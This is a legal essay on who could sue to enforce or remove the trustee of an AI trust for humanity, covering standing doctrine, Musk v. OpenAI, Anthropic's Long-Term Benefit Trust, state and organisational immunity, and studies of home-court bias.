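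The law therefore also lets some private claimants sue if they have a special interest in the charity. In a 1988 English case, the Court of Appeal looked for an interest "materially greater than, or different from" that of ordinary members of the public. New York's highest court took a similar approach in *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985). The foundation existed to help the employees of certain companies, and some of those employees sued when its directors tried to give its assets to another charity. The court let the case proceed because the employees belonged to a small, clearly defined group that the foundation was meant to favour. Donors may also have a claim, as Elon Musk argued in his case against OpenAI.

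A trust for all humanity has no small group of intended beneficiaries, so this test would exclude almost everyone. Its founders could enable some claimants to sue by giving them particular rights. If the deed reserved a tenth of the trustee's computing capacity for public hospitals in poor countries, a hospital that received nothing could sue for its share and present evidence of wider neglect.

### What would happen if any human could sue

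The simplest answer is to let anybody sue. South Africa's constitution comes close to this by letting anyone acting in the public interest go to court to enforce its bill of rights. If anybody could sue, no government or official could protect the trustee by refusing to bring a case. But an AI trust would have eight billion potential claimants, and some of them might be working for the trustee.

A trustee could pay a friend to bring a weak case, defeat it easily and then rely on the result against serious claimants. Something similar happened in *United States v. Johnson* (1943). A landlord who disliked wartime rent controls arranged for his tenant to sue him under them. The tenant neither paid nor met his lawyer. The trial judge declared the controls unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had the case dismissed after the government discovered the arrangement, but the ruling might have stood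 if nobody had investigated.

Honest claimants could also get a blameless trustee removed by suing one after another. Suppose a trustee who has done nothing wrong has a 99% chance of winning any one case. If a hundred people sue in turn and each gets a fresh hearing, the trustee has about a 37% chance of winning every case. After three hundred cases, the chance is about 5%. Real cases would not be independent, since judges read earlier rulings, but a single loss would still be enough to remove the trustee.

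Courts might contradict each other. One judge could order the trustee to release a medical model, and another could forbid it because the model might help someone make toxins. If two courts removed the trustee and named different successors, each successor would have a court order entitling it to the same model. When separate cases might impose incompatible duties on a defendant, an American federal judge can combine the claims into a single class action that members cannot leave. But no judge can do that for cases in other countries.

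The ICJ's open rule causes less trouble than one for individuals would, because it has few potential claimants. Myanmar warned that letting uninjured states sue would multiply disputes, but only about 150 states have joined the Genocide Convention. Eleven of them intervened in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) instead of bringing their own cases. An open rule for individuals would need another way to limit the number of cases.

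### Whether one defeat can bind eight billion people

Making the first judgment final for everyone would stop repeated suits, but it would take away the rights of people who had no part in the case. The leading American decision on this is *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). White property owners in part of Chicago had agreed not to sell or rent to Black people. The agreement would take effect only if the owners of 95% of the street frontage signed it. In an earlier lawsuit to enforce it, both sides had told the court that enough owners had signed, when in fact the signers owned only about 54% of the frontage.

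Carl Hansberry, a Black businessman, then bought a house in the area, and some of his new neighbours sued to make his family leave. The Illinois courts accepted that the 95% figure was false but held that the earlier judgment still bound all the owners as a class, including the man who had sold the house. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision. A judgment can bind absent people if someone in the case adequately represented them, but owners who wanted to enforce the agreement could not represent those who wanted to resist it.

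The rule would make it very hard for one judgment to bind all of humanity. If a patient sued for release of the delayed medicine and lost, people who wanted the trustee to be more careful could still sue, because the patient would not have represented them.

People who want the same thing are not automatically bound by each other's lawsuits either. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), an aircraft enthusiast sued for the plans of an old plane and lost. His friend then sued for the same documents with the same lawyer. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a shared interest, friendship and a shared lawyer did not bind the friend to the first result, although he would have been bound if he had been acting as the first man's agent. But the Court also recognised that the law may limit repeated suits over public wrongs that affect each claimant only indirectly. Most claims against an AI trustee would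 be of that kind, so its founders could probably restrict them.

Since an ICJ judgment binds only the parties, another state could have brought a similar claim if The Gambia had lost. The judges would probably have followed their earlier reasoning, but they would have had to hear the new claimant.

### Choosing a representative

A class action lets a few people sue for many, and its judgment binds the whole class. American judges must first check that the claimants' circumstances are typical of the class and that the claimants will protect the other members' interests. Judges must also approve any settlement, which makes collusion harder. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a single class of people exposed to asbestos because those already ill wanted generous payments at once, while those still healthy needed money left for decades later. A class containing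 all of humanity would have far deeper conflicts. A class action could work for a refused audit, since nearly every beneficiary would want the inspectors admitted, but not for the delayed medicine.

A government can also act as the representative, but it may do so badly. After a gas leak from an American-controlled pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, India passed a law giving its government the sole right to pursue their claims. State-owned institutions held about 22% of the company that ran the plant. The government had sought more than $3 billion in damages, but in 1989 it settled for $470 million without consulting the victims. The Rohingya could face a similar difficulty, because the claimant in their case is The Gambia. *Standing Is Not Representation* (Bajpai, 2026) raises the question, in its subtitle, of who speaks for the Rohingya in the compensation phase.

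A permission stage leaves open who can sue but requires a judge to approve the case before it begins. In England, a private person who wants to sue over the running of a charity usually needs the consent of the Charity Commission, the regulator, and can ask the High Court for permission if the Commission refuses. In an AI case, a judge could ask at this stage who was paying for the lawsuit, whether an earlier case had covered the same events, and whether the evidence was strong enough to justify a trial. The judge could also publish the claim so that others could join. However, a strict judge might reject a good claim because the trustee still holds the evidence.

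The founders could instead appoint a guardian, an independent official with a budget and a duty to sue when the evidence justified it. New Zealand did something similar for the Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. Two people act for the river, one nominated by the government and the other by Māori tribes with interests in it. The trust's guardian could have inspection rights that ordinary claimants lack, and so could find evidence before suing. But the trustee would need to influence only one office to be safe from challenge, especially if its home state chose the guardian.

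A guardian should not have the only right to sue. A sensible arrangement would let the guardian act first and let anyone else apply for permission to sue if the guardian refused or delayed. A person denied permission would lose only their own claim. If the guardian or an approved representative lost after a full trial, the result would bind everybody on the events in that case, unless there was collusion or important new evidence. This would limit repeated suits without making the guardian's judgment final.

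### Who speaks for future people

Future people are also beneficiaries of a trust for humanity, and they may eventually far outnumber the people alive now. They cannot sue, join a class or complain about their representative. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of children, acting through their parents, demanded that the government cancel all existing timber licences in the Philippines, whose constitution recognises a right to a balanced and healthful ecology. The Supreme Court held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come, because each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next.

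One judge, Florentino Feliciano, remarked that this seemed to give standing to everyone in the country, now or in the future. The ruling allowed the case to go to trial, but the claimants did not pursue it, and no judge cancelled the licences. The Philippines made the idea a regular procedure in 2010. Any Filipino citizen can now bring an environmental case on behalf of unborn generations, and the court must invite other interested people to join.

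Ordinary trusts often have unborn beneficiaries too, such as a settlor's future great-grandchildren. The Uniform Trust Code allows somebody with substantially identical interests to represent and bind them, provided there is no conflict of interest. A court can also appoint a representative, whom the Code allows to consider benefits to living members of the family. That makes sense when parents' security helps their children, but in an AI trust it could defeat the purpose of having a representative. A representative of future people might accept a dangerous experiment because it would make everyone alive today richer.

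Nobody alive has exactly the same interests as future people as a whole. Future people would benefit from medicines and knowledge that the trustee developed now, but they would also live with any disaster it caused, and they would have had no say in accepting the risk. Children's interests come closest, since they will live longest with the results, but a child who needs a medicine that caution would delay has good reason to favour speed. It would be safer to give future people a separate representative who has a duty only to them and can oppose the guardian in court.

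Such an office needs protection from the people who created it. Israel set up a parliamentary commission for future generations in 2001 but appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced the post to a deputy's role in 2012. Because future people cannot vote to protect this kind of representative, the founders of an AI trust should put the office's powers and funding in the founding deed or treaty, where neither the trustee nor its home state could remove them on its own.

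## National courts and the case against OpenAI

A representative of future people, like any other claimant, needs a court that can act against the trustee. If the trustee is a company, only national courts can currently do this. A judge in the company's home state can give orders to its directors, decide who lawfully holds office, and fine or jail people who disobey.

### How judges replace the people in charge

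The Bishop Estate, a charitable trust in Hawaii, used land and investments worth billions of dollars to support schools for Hawaiian children. In the late 1990s the state's attorney general accused its five trustees of serious mismanagement, and federal tax officials threatened to end the trust's tax exemption. In May 1999 judges in Honolulu removed four of the trustees, some only temporarily at first, and accepted the resignation of the fifth. Interim trustees took over, and the schools stayed open.

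Judges can also force owners to sell their company. In 2015 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two founders could no longer work together. The court put a lawyer in charge of the sale, which one founder opposed, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017.

Nobody doubted that these courts had power over the people and property involved. A company that operates worldwide can more easily dispute it.

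### Which courts have power over a company

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. In *Hanson v. Denckla* (1958), the US Supreme Court considered what gives a court this power over a trustee. Dora Donner had created a trust in 1935 with a Delaware bank as trustee. She later moved to Florida and died there, and her family disputed who should receive $400,000 of the trust's money. Courts in Florida and Delaware reached opposite conclusions.

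The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Florida had no power over the bank. Donner had received her income in Florida and most of the claimants lived there, but the bank had no office and did no business there. The Court required a defendant to have done something by which it "purposefully avails itself" of the privilege of acting in the state. By this reasoning, having beneficiaries in every country would not make a trustee answerable to every country's courts.

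An AI company that sells its services worldwide has done much more than Donner's bank. But in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court limited the claims that such sales allow a court to hear. Twenty-two residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker Daimler in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the country's former dictatorship kidnap and torture workers. California accounted for 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide sales. The Court held that these sales did not allow courts in California to hear a claim about events in Argentina. Courts can hear claims about anything a company has done, anywhere in the world, only where the company is "at home", which normally means where it is incorporated and where it has its main place of business.

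OpenAI is legally at home in Delaware and California. If an OpenAI model broke into a Texas hospital's computers, the hospital could probably sue in Texas, because the harm would arise from what the company did there. That would not give a Texas judge power over everything the company does.

Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the place of incorporation governs relations between a company, its directors and its stockholders. This protects directors from conflicting state laws on how to run a board. The rule does not prevent a court elsewhere from hearing the case, but a California judge asked to remove a Delaware company's directors would normally have to apply Delaware law. The European Union goes further for companies based there, because only the courts of the member state where a company has its seat can rule on the validity of its board's decisions.

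The internal affairs rule has exceptions, and one of them helped Elon Musk in his case against OpenAI.

### Musk's claim that OpenAI held a charitable trust

Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. According to the ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, they agreed early on that a foundation would own the technology and that it would be "used for the good of the world". Musk gave about $38 million by the court's count, although Fortune (2025) put the figure at around $45 million.

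By 2017 the founders thought they needed more money than donors would provide. In September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November, however, Brockman wrote in his private notes that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the organisation without Musk. Musk left the board in February 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

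Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in California in August 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which requires an intention to create a trust, some property and a charitable purpose. He said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. OpenAI denied making any such commitment. Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI break the trust.

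In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She called whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake. Fortune reported that she thought the balance of fairness would favour Musk if the donations had created a trust.

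On 15 January 2026 the judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to end the case without a trial. OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. She replied that since 1964 California courts had let people with a "special interest" in a charity sue. She also relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, which lists the settlor (the person who creates a trust) among those who may sue. In her view, Musk qualified on both grounds.

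OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given the money through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money but usually follows the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge held that Musk could still sue because the funds had paid OpenAI on his advice. She thought that ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

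OpenAI also objected, under the internal affairs rule, that a California charity statute could not apply to it because its nonprofit was a Delaware corporation. The judge held that the rule does not apply if another state has "a more significant relationship" to the parties and the events. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, where it also had its main office and had allegedly broken its duties. The state where an AI trustee is incorporated may therefore matter less than its founders expect, at least in a dispute over charitable assets.

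### The request for removal and the verdict

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk sought Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. According to Capital Brief, he also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their leadership roles and the for-profit conversion undone. If the court had granted these requests, the nonprofit would have remained trustee and regained more control, under different leaders.

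News reports gave different figures for the money Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) gives $150 billion, and Capital Brief gives more than $180 billion. The $134 billion figure is the most reliable because an expert presented it in court. All three are thousands of times larger than Musk's donations because they measure what the defendants allegedly gained rather than what he lost. Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable work.

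The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported eleven days of live testimony from more than twenty witnesses. The nine-person jury was only advisory, so the judge could have departed from its findings, and she planned to decide remedies without the jury. She also stopped the AI researcher Stuart Russell from telling jurors that advanced AI might cause human extinction, because she thought it would prejudice them. The trial was about what OpenAI's founders had promised Musk, not whether the company was a safe guardian of the technology.

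On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. It answered only the questions about timing. According to The American Bazaar, the claim for breach of trust failed if the harm dated from before 5 August 2021, three years before Musk sued. The cutoff was 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until Microsoft's investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed to the for-profit subsidiary it had announced in 2019.

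Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Wazzan had been testifying about remedies for only an hour when the jury finished, so the judge never ruled on whether to remove Altman or Brockman.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyer planned to ask for permission to appeal before the trial court had dealt with the remaining claims. Goldman notes that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

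### What the case means for a company trustee

*Musk v. Altman* shows that an American court will hear a claim that an AI company's leaders betrayed a charitable purpose. The judge did not treat the subject as too political or too vague. But Musk was able to sue because he was a donor, and almost nobody else could have done the same. A patient in Kenya, for example, is one of the people OpenAI promised to benefit, but could not sue as Musk did without having donated.

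The court did not decide whether Musk's donations created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it, so it is unknown whether a judge would have removed Altman and Brockman for a breach. The 2025 agreements with two attorneys general make these questions harder, because a judge might hesitate to undo a restructuring that the officials responsible for charities had agreed not to oppose.

Time limits could be a serious problem for any trust for humanity. OpenAI changed its structure in several stages over about six years, and most outsiders could not see the contracts. If each step is small, a claimant may wait for clearer evidence and then find that the deadline has passed. But a claim for removal need not depend on old events. The Privy Council in *Letterstedt* asked whether the trustee should stay, so a claimant could rely on recent conduct, such as a refusal to admit inspectors.

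In test case A, a claimant who wanted to replace the OpenAI Foundation's directors would probably have to satisfy Delaware law. One Delaware statute allows the Court of Chancery to remove a corporation's director only after a court has found that the director breached the duty of loyalty or has convicted the director of a felony connected with the job. The Court of Chancery must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the corporation.

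If the directors secretly owned a drug company and sold it cheap access to the AI, that would be a strong case of disloyalty. The harm must be to the corporation, but a judge might accept that a nonprofit suffers harm when its directors work against its purpose. An honest decision to delay a medicine would not qualify. Under the statute, the corporation can apply for removal, as can a stockholder on its behalf, but the general public cannot. For a nonprofit without stockholders, an attorney general is the most likely claimant.

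### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, another leading AI company, has an actual trust in its structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

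*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Both could be right if the trust can block only a few exceptional decisions. Either way, its main power is to choose directors, so a court that replaced all the trustees would change who controlled Anthropic's board.

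Few people have the right to ask a court to remove a trustee. Under terms that Anthropic published in 2023, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The company may be unwilling to act because the trustees choose most of its board. Stockholders are more independent, but they are likely to sue trustees for putting humanity's interests ahead of profits, not for neglecting those interests.

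Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out three ways to amend the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders acts without the trustees' consent. The required share rises over time.

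The second route should now be closed, since the trust can fill four of the seven seats. The third is more important because it could let investors weaken or end the trust without going to court. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such power in the company's charter in early October and concluded it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust's power has no end date but that amendments are possible.

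The new filing may change who could use the third route, because it gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. If those votes count towards the supermajority, no amendment can pass without the founders. Otherwise, outside investors might be able to amend the trust by themselves.

A member of the public would find it very hard to get a trustee removed. Delaware's statute on removal, like the Uniform Trust Code, lets a court act on its own initiative or at the request of the settlor, another trustee or a beneficiary. Anthropic set up its trust as a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries in the usual sense. An outsider could only send the court evidence and hope it acted. The attorney general could step in if the trust were charitable, but the trustees must also consider stockholders' financial interests.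 That mixture might defeat the argument that the trust is charitable, much as the words "benevolence and liberality" defeated the same argument in Morice v Bishop of Durham.

Suing the directors is also difficult. Anthropic says it created the trust partly because a public benefit corporation's directors are not "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue such directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. At that valuation, 2% would cost $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and a charity with that much to invest could qualify.

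Such a charity could force Anthropic to defend its conduct in court, but it would probably lose unless the directors had been dishonest or careless. Delaware law protects an informed and disinterested decision if any person of sound judgment would have approved it.

Founders who want outsiders to be able to enforce a trust like Anthropic's should say so in the trust agreement and publish it. Fortune (2026) quotes the law professor Jesse Fried's advice to imagine successors "who are not as congenial" as the people now in charge. If only insiders can enforce the trust, enforcement depends on those successors being willing to sue one another.

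### Judgments from other countries

A claimant with no right to sue in Delaware might try a court abroad. French judges, for example, could hear a claim about an AI company's conduct in France and might order the company to replace its directors, but the order would have no automatic effect in the United States. In *Hanson*, Delaware did not have to obey even a Florida judgment, because the Florida court had lacked power over the trustee.

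American states usually recognise foreign judgments for money if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed a fair procedure. They have more discretion over other kinds of order. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 makes recognition easier between its members, but the United States has signed but not ratified it. The Convention also excludes judgments on the validity of companies and of their boards' decisions, so ratification might not help a claimant who had won a removal order.

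A foreign judgment can achieve little, as the case against the oil company Chevron shows. In 2013 Ecuador's highest court upheld an order for Chevron to pay about $9.5 billion over pollution in the Amazon. Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador, so the claimants had to look for assets in other countries. In 2014 a judge in New York found that the claimants' lawyers had won the case through fraud and bribery, and barred them from profiting from it in the United States. Courts in Canada and elsewhere also refused to help the claimants collect.

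A foreign court has power over companies and property inside its country. It could stop OpenAI's local subsidiary from selling a model, or order the seizure of servers that hold a copy of the weights. Either order might cost the company enough to make it negotiate. But the foundation would still appoint the company's directors, and engineers in California would still have the model.

### When the trustee is a government

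In test case B, a government's own judges would hear the claim against it. The United States has already faced a similar lawsuit. For more than a century the federal government has managed land and money in trust for individual Native Americans. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation, sued on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders because officials could not say how much money their accounts should hold.

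The courts found that the government had breached its duties as trustee. The trial judge held cabinet members in contempt and appointed a monitor to investigate the Interior Department, which ran the accounts. In 2003 an appeals court ruled that the judge had no authority to appoint the monitor over the department's objection, and overturned one of the contempt findings. Cobell's side wanted an outside receiver to take over the accounts, but no court ordered this. The government settled for $3.4 billion in 2009 and remained the trustee.

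Sovereign immunity, which protects a state from lawsuits it has not consented to, helps explain the result. Congress has consented to many claims that ask a court to stop unlawful action by a federal agency, so an AI agency that ignored a statute requiring audits could be ordered to carry them out. But Congress has not given judges a general power to hand a federal programme to somebody else, and a request that they do so could also fail under the political question doctrine.

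Courts in other countries have even less power. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the ICJ considered Italian rulings that let victims of Nazi forced labour and massacres sue Germany in Italy. Although Germany admitted that the acts were crimes, the ICJ held by twelve votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity, because even the gravest breaches of international law do not remove a state's immunity. A breach of a duty to humanity probably would not remove it either.

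Most countries make an exception to state immunity for commercial activity. If a government sold access to its AI and cut off a paying hospital in Brazil, the hospital might be able to sue over the contract in a Brazilian court. But a judge would probably consider the choice of who controls the project a sovereign decision, especially if the armed forces used the same models. Property that a state uses for public purposes also has separate protection from seizure, so a claimant who won could not simply take the computers.

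Secrecy can defeat a case that survives these rules. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft that had been testing secret equipment, and asked for the accident report. The air force refused, and the Supreme Court held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. The judges accepted the government's claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

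The state secrets privilege can also protect a private company. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it arranged flights on which the Central Intelligence Agency took them to be tortured. The US government joined the case to claim the privilege. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the lawsuit by six votes to five, because any trial would risk exposing secrets. The same court hears appeals from federal judges in California, so the decision could affect test case A. If OpenAI's alleged breach involved secret military work, the government could ask a judge to end the case before anyone examined the evidence.

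### When the trustee is a treaty organisation

Test case C depends mainly on the immunity of international organisations. States give them immunity so that no single member can control them through its courts. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court narrowed this immunity. The corporation, part of the World Bank Group, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen said that the plant had polluted their air and water and that the corporation had failed to enforce its own environmental conditions. They sued the corporation in Washington, where it is based.

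A US statute of 1945 gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. The corporation argued that this meant the almost complete immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that it meant the immunity they have today, which does not cover certain commercial activities. The villagers still lost, because lower courts decided that their complaint was essentially about events in India and so the commercial exception did not apply. The Supreme Court had also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can give it stronger immunity than the statute does.

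The United Nations has that stronger protection. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area and Dutch peacekeepers had failed to protect. An association of victims' relatives, the Mothers of Srebrenica, sued the UN and the Netherlands in Dutch courts, which held that the UN was immune. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the relatives' complaint that this immunity violated their right of access to a court, even though they had no other way to bring a claim against the UN.

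The relatives had some success against the Netherlands. In 2019 its Supreme Court held the state liable for a small part of the losses suffered by the families of about 350 victims, because Dutch soldiers had helped send the men out of the Dutch compound, where they could have stayed. Claimants against an AI organisation might likewise sue a member state in its own courts over its officials' actions. They could win compensation, but the organisation would keep its models.

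If the AI organisation in test case C had its data centres in the United States, *Jam* might let a customer sue it there over a commercial contract. A claim that it had neglected the rest of the world would be much weaker, because the decisions would be governmental and much of the harm would occur abroad. An American judge who removed the organisation as trustee would also be overriding a treaty on behalf of one member's legal system.

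The founders could avoid the immunity problem by waiving immunity in the treaty for specified breaches. They could also place the weights and data centres in an ordinary company that the member states owned. Urenco, which enriches uranium under a treaty between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, is a company under British law. Courts in the country where the AI company was incorporated could replace its directors if the treaty and the company's constitution allowed it. The other member states would have to accept that one country's judges had this power, and that its government might try to protect the company from those judges.

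## Whether courts favour their own country's companies

Other countries might distrust the judges as well as the government. A court that can replace a company's directors usually sits in the company's home state, which may rely on the company for jobs, tax revenue and military strength. No court has yet heard a claim to remove a trustee for humanity, so the evidence on whether judges would be fair comes from other disputes, many of them over patents.

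### What counts as home bias

Home bias is a court's tendency to favour a domestic party over a foreign one with an equally strong case. The ideal test would run the same trial twice and change only one party's nationality. *Xenophobia in American Courts* (Moore, 2003) reports that a jury-consulting firm did this with mock jurors, who reached different decisions when the firm changed the defendant from American to Japanese. The firm sold advice to companies that feared such prejudice, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Real trials happen only once, so researchers have to compare different cases and rule out other explanations.

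Another possible explanation is that the law itself favours domestic companies. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law targeted apps controlled by foreign adversaries, so an American owner would not have had to sell. The justices also gave weight to Congress's view of the danger, as judges often do on national security. Judges with no bias towards American companies could therefore have reached the same result.

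When courts defer to the government on security, domestic companies can lose too. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a Pentagon decision that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because the judges were reluctant to interfere with military purchasing. A judge in an AI trustee's home state might side with the government for the same reason, whatever the claimant's nationality.

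Selection bias is the hardest explanation to rule out. People settle or abandon most disputes, so the cases that reach judgment are not a random sample.

### How foreigners can win more often in a biased court

In 1996 the law professors Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg published a study of more than 90,000 civil cases in US federal courts. Foreigners won 63% of the cases between an American and a foreigner. As Whytock (2023) recounts in *Sticky Beliefs About Transnational Litigation*, Clermont and Eisenberg thought that foreigners feared American courts and disliked litigating far from home, and so fought only the cases they were most likely to win. They did not think the courts favoured foreigners.

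A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 local people and 100 foreigners each have a dispute with a local company, and in each group sixty have strong cases and forty have weak ones. The court is biased, so a foreigner is 15 percentage points less likely to win than a local with an equally strong case. All the locals sue, but the foreigners sue only if their case is strong.

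| | Local claimants | Foreign claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a strong case | 90% | 75% |
| Chance of winning a weak case | 40% | 25% |
| Strong cases brought | 60 | 60 |
| Weak cases brought | 40 | 0 |
| Expected wins | 70 of 100 | 45 of 60 |
| Success rate | 70% | 75% |

The foreigners do better overall, although the court treats every one of them worse. If they had all sued, they would have won only 55 of 100 cases.

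A fair court can also appear biased. If suing a foreign company costs more, claimants will do it only when they have a strong case, and foreign defendants will lose more often than local ones.

Using later data, Clermont and Eisenberg (2007) found in *Xenophilia or Xenophobia in U.S. Courts?* that foreign and domestic claimants' success rates had converged by 2001. Foreign claimants then did better again for a while after the September 11 attacks. Clermont and Eisenberg suggested that foreigners had become less afraid of American courts after the Cold War, and that the attacks revived their fear. This fits the selection theory, but it does not show that the courts were fair, because selection can conceal a large bias, as the example shows.

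### Patent trials and share prices

How selectively foreigners sue is easier to study in patent law because public records show how many patents they own. Moore, a law professor, examined all 4,247 patent cases that ended in US district courts in 1999 and 2000. Foreign inventors obtained 45% of US patents, but foreign owners brought only 13% of the lawsuits, which suggests that they chose their cases carefully. Even so, Americans won 64% of the cases against foreigners that juries decided, while foreigners won 56% of those that judges decided.

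Moore also compared how often patent holders won against different opponents:

| Patent holder | Accused infringer | Won before a jury | Won before a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 71% | 29% |
| American | Foreign | 82% | 35% |
| Foreign | American | 38% | 31% |
| Foreign | Foreign | 67% | 24% |

Foreign patent holders did well before juries against other foreigners but badly against Americans. Weak patents cannot easily explain this, because there is no obvious reason for foreigners to have better patents only when they sue each other. The sample included only thirty-six jury claims between an American and a foreigner, so Moore also collected the patent trials from 1990 to 2000. Americans had won 72% of the 127 jury trials between an American and a foreigner in that period.

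Lawyers sometimes encourage prejudice against foreign companies. In 1995 a Mississippi businessman sued Loewen, a Canadian funeral company, over a contract. His lawyers reminded the jury that he had fought for his country, and the jurors awarded him $500 million in a dispute over businesses worth about $8.5 million. An international tribunal later condemned the trial but dismissed Loewen's claim against the United States.

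Judges, not juries, normally decide whether to remove a trustee, so Moore's results are fairly reassuring. Moore thought judges might be less prejudiced, partly because they have to explain their findings in writing. But *The Home Court Advantage in International Corporate Litigation* (Bhattacharya, Galpin and Haslem, 2006) found the opposite pattern.

Researchers studied federal lawsuits filed between 1995 and 2000 against publicly traded companies, including 2,361 against American companies and 715 against foreign ones. Share prices fell further when the defendant was foreign. The median loss was $930,000 for foreign companies and $366,000 for American ones. Investors seemed to have good reason to react this way. After adjusting for company size, industry, type of case and selection, the researchers estimated that an American defendant had a 78% chance of winning a product liability case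 that went to judgment in 2000, against 63% for a foreign one. They found this American advantage in cases decided by judges but not by juries.

The study's raw counts suggest that the gap between American and foreign defendants comes mainly from patent cases. In those cases, American defendants won 80 of 104 judgments and foreign defendants won only 10 of 24. In product liability cases, both groups won 87.5%. Across all non-patent cases, foreign defendants won 84% and Americans 83%. These counts don't include the adjustments in the researchers' model, but only 81 judgments involved a foreign defendant, so a handful of patent cases could account for much of the gap. The researchers also usually could not tell whether the claimant was American.

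A much larger study, *Economic nationalism and the home court advantage* (Nandkumar, Choudhury and Jandhyala, 2024), examined 58,754 patent disputes in US district courts between 1983 and 2016 and found that domestic companies did better than foreign ones. A summary from the Indian School of Business, *Why Domestic Companies Win More Lawsuits in Local Courts*, gives the size of the effect. American patent holders were 10% more likely to win against a foreign challenger than against an American one. Foreign companies were 14% less likely to succeed against an American opponent than against another foreign company. Judgments in cases between an American patent holder and a foreign challenger were also 15% more likely to contain nationalistic language, and the home advantage was larger under conservative judges.

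According to the summary, the study does not conclude that judges are biased, because judges' beliefs naturally affect how they use their discretion. But if a foreign company lost because of those beliefs, and its case was as strong as a domestic company's, the result was home bias, even if the judge did not mean to be unfair. Selection is a better reason for caution. American companies may sue foreigners only when their case is especially good, which could still explain part of the gap.

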